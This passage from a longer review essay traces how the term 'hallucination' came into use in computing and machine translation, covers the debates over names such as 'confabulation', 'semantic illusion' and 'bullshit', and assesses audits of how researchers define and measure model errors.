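The word was in use in computing long before neural translation. Pearson (2024), in *Why “Hallucination”?*, discusses Tait's 1982 Cambridge thesis, *Automatic summarising of English texts*, which describes a program that summarizes short texts using stored predictions about what texts on a topic usually contain. Tait complained that an earlier program, FRUMP, tended to find the content it expected in the texts it was given, whether or not that content was there. He called this "the hallucination of matches".

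FRUMP's failure resembles detached translation, although FRUMP was not a neural network. The medical translator also turned unfamiliar sentences into the kind of text it had learned to expect. Tait suggested that a system in this position should produce no analysis and indicate that it could not process the text, which researchers would now call abstention.

In image processing, the word had a favourable meaning. Eric Mjolsness used it in a 1985 thesis for a network that produced clean fingerprint patterns from random input, as a step towards cleaning up real prints. Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade's "Hallucinating Faces" (2000) presented an algorithm that enlarged small pictures of faces. The hallucination was the added pixels, which the algorithm deliberately invented from what faces usually look like because the small picture lacked the detail. Pearson observes that it worked on very poor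 images because it pushed every input towards a face.

The claim that researchers already described hallucination as a failure of statistical translation in the 2000s appears to rest on a model by Deng (2005) and William Byrne, which does not support it. In their model, either a word of the source or an empty "null" word generates each phrase of a translation. A variable they call the hallucination sequence records which of the two did so:

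h_k = 1 if a source word generates phrase k; h_k = 0 if the null word does

The null word is there because good translations contain words with no counterpart in the source, such as the "do" in "Do you know him?" The variable therefore describes an ordinary part of translation. This paper did not use "hallucination" to mean an error, though others of the period may have.

In a May 2015 blog post about small neural language models, Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI later that year, used "hallucination" to describe a web address that one of the models had made up. *Confidently Nonsensical?* (Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as the first use of the word in the modern deep-learning era. Karpathy's model had no sentence to translate and no document to summarize, so its error was closer to the false dissertation title than to the leaflet sentence. By 2018,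 Agarwal and colleagues had used the word for translation, in the title of their paper, and Rohrbach and colleagues had used it for captions. The term therefore did not simply pass from translation to chat models.

Maynez and colleagues applied the word "hallucination" to summaries in 2020. They also distinguished *faithfulness*, agreement with the document, from *factuality*, agreement with world knowledge. Ji and colleagues adopted this distinction in their 2022 survey, which covered translation, summarization, dialogue, question answering and other tasks. They hoped that comparing tasks would encourage researchers in separate fields to work together. They wrote that research on hallucination in question answering was still at an early stage and had no standard definition of the term.

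Chatbot developers had already begun to define the word without reference to a source. When Meta released BlenderBot 2 in July 2021, it warned of hallucinations, meaning "confident statements that are not true". After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, this sense spread beyond computer science. In *AI Hallucinations* (2024), Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta found hardly any definitions of AI hallucination in other fields before ChatGPT's launch.

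### Arguments over the name

Smith and colleagues argued in 2023 that "hallucination" implies that a model perceives something, and proposed "confabulation" instead. In medicine, confabulation means producing a false memory without intending to deceive. *Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) adds that the term is more considerate of people with mental illness and that healthy people also confabulate when they reconstruct a memory. The US standards agency, NIST, also uses "confabulation".

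The objection about mental illness comes from psychiatry. Østergaard and a co-author wrote in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that AI systems have no senses and that the "hallucination" metaphor stigmatizes people with schizophrenia. But as Maleki and colleagues point out, "confabulation" and "delusion" are also connected to mental illness. They prefer "fabrication", "stochastic parroting" and "hasty generalization". The last two suggest causes, so they are hard to apply before anyone knows why a system failed.

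In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) reject both "hallucination" and "confabulation" in favor of "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech made without concern for the truth. They argue that a model produces true and false statements by the same process, so a special word for the false ones is misleading. Pearson also prefers "bullshit".

They are right that the same training produces both kinds of statement, but "indifferent" is too strong for some chat models. Ferrando and colleagues found internal directions in Gemma that respond to whether a name is familiar and affect whether the model answers. A word that covers all output also does little to explain why a system fails on one input and succeeds on another.

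Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, propose replacing the word with six terms from psychology, including source amnesia, suggestibility and confabulation. A term from psychology can suggest a cause that nobody has tested, as their use of "recency effect" shows. In March 2023 GPT-4 correctly answered that 17,077 is prime, but in June it answered that the number is not prime. They suggest that feedback from users who preferred answers confirming their own beliefs might have caused this change. They call this speculation, and such feedback seems unlikely to have affected a question about a prime number.

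United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’* (2025) makes the strongest charge against the word. It argues that "hallucination" obscures real causes such as incomplete data, misleads the public, excuses developers and slows progress towards reliable systems. It gives no evidence from research that the word slows progress. The article objects to terms borrowed from human psychology, but one of its proposed replacements, "model confabulation", also contains one.

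Ji and colleagues defend "hallucination" by analogy: hallucinated text reads as if it had a real basis, much as a person's hallucination feels like a real perception. The analogy works best for tasks with a source. When Whisper transcribes words from a recording that contains no speech, its output comes close to the medical definition of a hallucination, a percept without a stimulus. A closed-book question comes with no such source, and "confabulation" better describes how the model fills the gap. Sui and colleagues report that researchers commonly use the two words interchangeably, although they could reserve one for each failure.

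### What counts as a confabulation

Authors who prefer "confabulation" do not agree on what it means. Farquhar and colleagues, who developed semantic entropy, use the word for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily when someone repeats the question. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use it for errors where no equivalent wording of the question produces the right answer and none of the model's replies expresses uncertainty. If some equivalent wording does produce the right answer, they call the error a *semantic illusion*.

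The term "semantic illusion" comes from a question psychologists have asked people: "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many answer "two", even though they know it was Noah. Kim and colleagues apply the term to models that have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it.

The next table compares the two definitions for a question that a model first answers wrongly and with confidence.

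| Answers on further attempts | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The same wrong answer every time | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| Various wrong answers, never the right one | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Various answers, sometimes the right one | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |

A detector could therefore do well on one group's confabulations and badly on the other's. Semantic entropy, for example, misses an error that a model repeats every time, but such an error is clearly a confabulation under Kim and colleagues' definition.

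Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on closed-book questions. They asked each question in up to 30 rephrasings that gave no hints, with several instructions and five settings for choosing words. About ten rephrasings gave fairly stable labels, which agreed with those from the full set at about 0.8 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. More rephrasings can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, because one right answer is enough to label an error a semantic illusion. The measured share of confabulations is therefore an upper limit on how often the knowledge is out of reach.

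One right answer is also rather weak evidence of knowledge. Suppose that a model guesses and has a 5% chance of being right each time, independently of its other guesses. Its chance of at least one right answer is

1 − 0.95^n

which is 40% for ten attempts and 79% for thirty. In the experiment, the median semantic illusion drew a right answer from only 17% of the rephrasings in Gemma and 13% in Llama. For a question with thousands of possible answers, being right four times out of thirty is good evidence that the model has stored something. If there are only a few plausible answers, luck may be enough.

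### Methods retested by type of error

Kim and colleagues then retested 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The table shows their averages for the seven detectors that rely on uncertainty estimates. In the second half, one instruction invited the model to answer "I don't know" if uncertain.

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No invitation to abstain** | | | |
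| Share of labelled errors | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Missed by the detectors | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Corrected, of those detected | 4% | 30% | 0% |
| **With an invitation to abstain** | | | |
| Share of labelled errors | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Missed by the detectors | 50% | 36% | 31% |
| Corrected, of those detected | 2% | 30% | 0.4% |

Correction methods fixed a much larger share of semantic illusions than of confabulations, and the difference held across methods. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations, while other approaches corrected almost none. Some difference is expected because a semantic illusion is by definition an error the model can get right under other conditions. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods used only the original question, and that the difference also appears for methods that do no rephrasing. The distinction is therefore useful for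 choosing a remedy, even if it does not establish two separate causes.

The detection results are less clear. Miss rates varied widely across the seven detectors, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points, so the gap between 50% and 36% may depend heavily on which detectors were chosen. The 50% also applies only to the few confabulations that remained after the invitation to abstain.

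The invitation moved most confabulations into the category of expressed uncertainty. The models may still have made false claims on these questions, because a question goes into this category if the model never answers it correctly and expresses uncertainty at least once under any of the conditions. A user who asked such a question in its original wording could still get a confident false answer, and the scheme would not count that answer as a hallucination. But if a model first says "I don't know" and later answers a rephrased version correctly, the scheme labels the question a semantic illusion, which counts as a hallucination. This conflicts with Kim and colleagues' own view that only confident errors should count.

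Nobody has applied their test to translation, but Guerreiro, Voita and Martins found that when a German–English system hallucinates, further attempts usually produce a good translation, and Tang and colleagues found the same for ALMA. This suggests that most of these errors would count as semantic illusions. The comparison is approximate, because a sentence usually has many acceptable translations and a factual question often has one right answer. But it fits the evidence that translation systems tend to fail on sentences they can translate, while many closed-book errors concern facts a model cannot produce.

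### What the audits counted

Three audits have documented how loosely researchers use the word. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers on language technology, for work published up to 19 March 2024. They found 164 papers and kept the 103 that dealt substantially with hallucination. Only 44 of these defined the term, while 87 tried to measure it, so at least 43 measured hallucination without defining it. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues identified 31 different frameworks among the definitions.

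The emphasis of a definition depended on the task. Translation papers mostly defined hallucination as content that the source does not support, while papers on conversational AI also considered fluency and agreement with facts. Conversational AI was the largest group, with 38 of the 103 papers, compared with 12 for translation, so a summary of the field that pools all the papers gives conversational AI about three times as much weight as translation.

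The audit is itself inconsistent. In its history of the term, extrinsic hallucinations ignore the source altogether, but in its table of definitions, they are outputs nobody can verify from the source. The fork beside the broccoli fits only the second description. The table also defines "plausibility" as how incorrect or unbelievable a text appears, close to the opposite of what most authors mean.

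Maleki and colleagues searched more widely, in 14 databases covering medicine, computer science and other fields from January 2013 to October 2023. They read the 3,753 records they found, some of which probably appeared in more than one database, and collected 333 definitions of hallucination in language models. They found no consistent definition, even within translation, where one paper described the output as fluent but inadequate and another as abnormal and unrelated to the source. They narrowed the search differently in each database, so the 333 definitions are a broad collection, but their frequencies are weak evidence of how common each definition is in the literature as a whole.

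Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers on text from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, all with "hallucination" in the title.

| Definition of hallucination | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Any factual error | 40% |
| A confident or plausible error | 35% |
| Output unfaithful to a supplied document or context | 21% |
| Output that is inconsistent with itself | 4% |

They also surveyed 24 first authors of papers on hallucination. Twenty-three thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said they had done so in their own work. Asked which dimensions matter most for classifying hallucinations, 79% chose whether the model lacks the knowledge or misapplies it, and 75% chose whether the error arises in training or in use. Only 8 to 17% chose each of the other options, which were the type of task, the kind of input and whether a system handles several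 kinds of input.

So most of these authors would classify errors by cause, and we would have to do the same to decide whether translation errors and false answers belong together. But 24 people are a small sample, and authors who reply to a survey about definitions may care more about definitions than other authors do.

The audit itself pools the two failures. Its 91 papers include Dale and colleagues' study of translation detectors, which it classifies as treating all incorrect outputs alike instead of separating hallucination from uncertainty. But that study used an ordinary translation system that could not express uncertainty, so there were no expressions of uncertainty to separate from hallucinations.

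Pooling also raises a figure from Kim and colleagues, who state that 77% of hallucination methods either treat uncertainty and hallucination alike or use one as a proxy for the other. That figure includes the 25% of papers they had set aside earlier for defining hallucination as unfaithful or inconsistent output. Without those, it is about 52% of all the papers, still a majority.

### Looking for effects on research

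A vague term does not by itself change anyone's experiments. To show that the word misdirected research, critics would need cases in which researchers chose a measure, remedy or explanation because the two failures shared a name. The audits did not look for such cases, but some of the literature comes close to providing them.

Sui and colleagues argue that confabulation reflects a tendency to tell coherent stories when information is missing. To support this, they scored replies from three dialogue datasets for *narrativity*, or how much a text resembles a story. Hallucinated replies scored higher in all three, averaging 0.620 against 0.518 in FaithDial, 0.658 against 0.561 in BEGIN and 0.655 against 0.638 in HaluEval.

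But people wrote the FaithDial replies, and the labels record whether each reply keeps to a supplied passage. Someone who answered with a true story about their own dog would be labelled as hallucinating if the story was not in the passage. Sui and colleagues nevertheless call the replies without that label "truth" and use the comparison to draw conclusions about how language models fill gaps in their knowledge. They treat a measure of faithfulness to a source as evidence about false statements of fact, and the use of "hallucination" for both made that step easy to miss. HaluEval contains text from ChatGPT, but there the difference was only 0.017.

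In 2022, Ji and colleagues similarly counted it as hallucination when a language model reproduces someone's real phone number from its training data, because the number does not appear in the model's input. This follows from defining hallucination as unfaithfulness to a source. But when a model answers from memory, this definition groups a true and possibly harmful disclosure with an invented number, and the two need different remedies.

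Recent surveys also apply old explanations to new systems. In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) discuss beam search and exposure bias, and cite evidence from summarization and translation alongside evidence from chat models. They describe a result shown only in text generation tasks, then say the principle applies to large language models in general. They also cite "Wang and Sennrich" for the claim that vague questions increase the risk of false information. If they mean the 2020 translation paper, the citation is wrong, because that paper studied unfamiliar text and training methods and contained no questions.

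Their summary table lists ten causes, none of which is a reward for guessing. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) includes "source-reference divergence" among the causes in language models. Ji and colleagues used this term for training pairs whose target text contains information missing from the source. Such pairs can teach a translator or summarizer to add unsupported content, and they can do the same to a chat model trained on documents paired with answers. Pretraining on ordinary text has no obvious counterpart, because that text has no separate source and target.

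These surveys show that an explanation for one failure can be applied to another with the same name without new evidence. Their influence on experiments is harder to establish. Lamba et al. analyzed only 30 papers, after excluding 58 whose full text was unavailable, so their analysis may not represent the field well. Experimenters also did not take exposure bias in language models for granted. Arora et al. and He et al. measured it directly and disagreed about how much it mattered.

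### Retrieval and abstention

Critics could also blame the word for making retrieval a popular remedy. Cossio, for example, treats retrieval systems as indispensable on the grounds that any computable model will inevitably hallucinate. The audit by Kim and colleagues gives some support to the complaint that researchers turn to outside knowledge too quickly. In 14 of the 31 papers they followed to this step, researchers concluded that fixing errors at least partly required external knowledge or retraining. In about 10 of those 14, the researchers had not checked whether rephrasing the question or changing how the model chooses words would help. In the other 17 papers, researchers reduced errors without new knowledge, so retrieval was not the only remedy they considered.

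Researchers are also unlikely to have borrowed retrieval from translation, where the system already has the source text. Companies would want retrieval whatever the failure was called, because it lets their chatbots use recent news or private documents.

Retrieval gives a chat model a source, which the model can then neglect. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, Llama without special training answered more questions correctly when given documents, but it gave no fewer false answers because it abstained less. Measures of faithfulness are appropriate when a model has retrieved documents, though they fit closed-book questions badly.

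There is little evidence that the shared word delayed attention to abstention, though this looks like a better case for the critics because older translation systems could not abstain, so tests that rewarded it were of no use. Tait's 1982 proposal shows that the word can be used alongside the idea of abstention. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also list calibration studies from 2022 and 2023 among the early attempts to detect hallucination in language models. The benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticized are mostly general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, graded right or wrong much like ordinary exams, and nothing suggests that this grading came from translation research.

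### What carried over, and what else could explain it

Some ideas have been useful for both failures. Low word probabilities can reveal bad translations and wrong answers, although they are unreliable for both. Contrastive decoding helped Llama 2 on sentences that it tended to translate unfaithfully, but most of the method's apparent gains on questions about images came from making "yes" answers more likely in general. Methods that measure how much the source contributes to a translation worked for detached translations in both older systems and some language models. The shared label may have helped researchers find this work, but they may also have found it because the systems are built alike and both fields use the same statistical tools.

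A strong alternative explanation for the spread of faithfulness measures is that faithfulness is easier to measure than truth. A researcher who has a source text can compare the output with it, often automatically. Without a source, someone has to find out whether the output is true. This difference would favour faithfulness measures even if every researcher always distinguished the two failures.

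Many researchers have distinguished the two failures while using one word for both. The 2023 survey *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* sorts hallucinations by whether they conflict with the input, earlier output or facts. Other surveys distinguish "faithfulness hallucination" from "factuality hallucination", and Bang and colleagues' HalluLens benchmark (2025) separates hallucination from factual accuracy. The unified definition by Liu and colleagues covers both failures but requires authors to name the reference used to judge what is true. That requirement would have exposed the problem with the dialogue datasets. Kim and colleagues instead narrow hallucination to confident errors. Their definition could apply to translation, but they tested it only on closed-book questions.

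The survey of authors also counts against the idea that the word caused the confusion. If it had led researchers to mistake uncertainty for hallucination, few would have said the two should be separate, but 23 of 24 did. Only 4 had separated them in their own work, which suggests that convenience, available datasets or the habits of the field kept the others from doing so. The survey did not cover translation and question answering, so it cannot rule out confusion between those.

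A more direct test would compare researchers who studied the same errors under different names. Work on "factuality", "truthfulness" and "calibration" has also dealt with false answers, not always calling them hallucinations. If those researchers turned to abstention earlier, or relied less on measures of faithfulness to a source, it would be more likely that the word caused the delay elsewhere. One could also trace the citations in papers that applied a remedy from translation to closed-book questions, to see whether they had any reason for trying it besides the shared name. None of the three audits included either comparison. They provide good evidence that researchers used "hallucination" loosely, but the evidence that this changed what they studied consists of a few questionable measurements and some passages in surveys.
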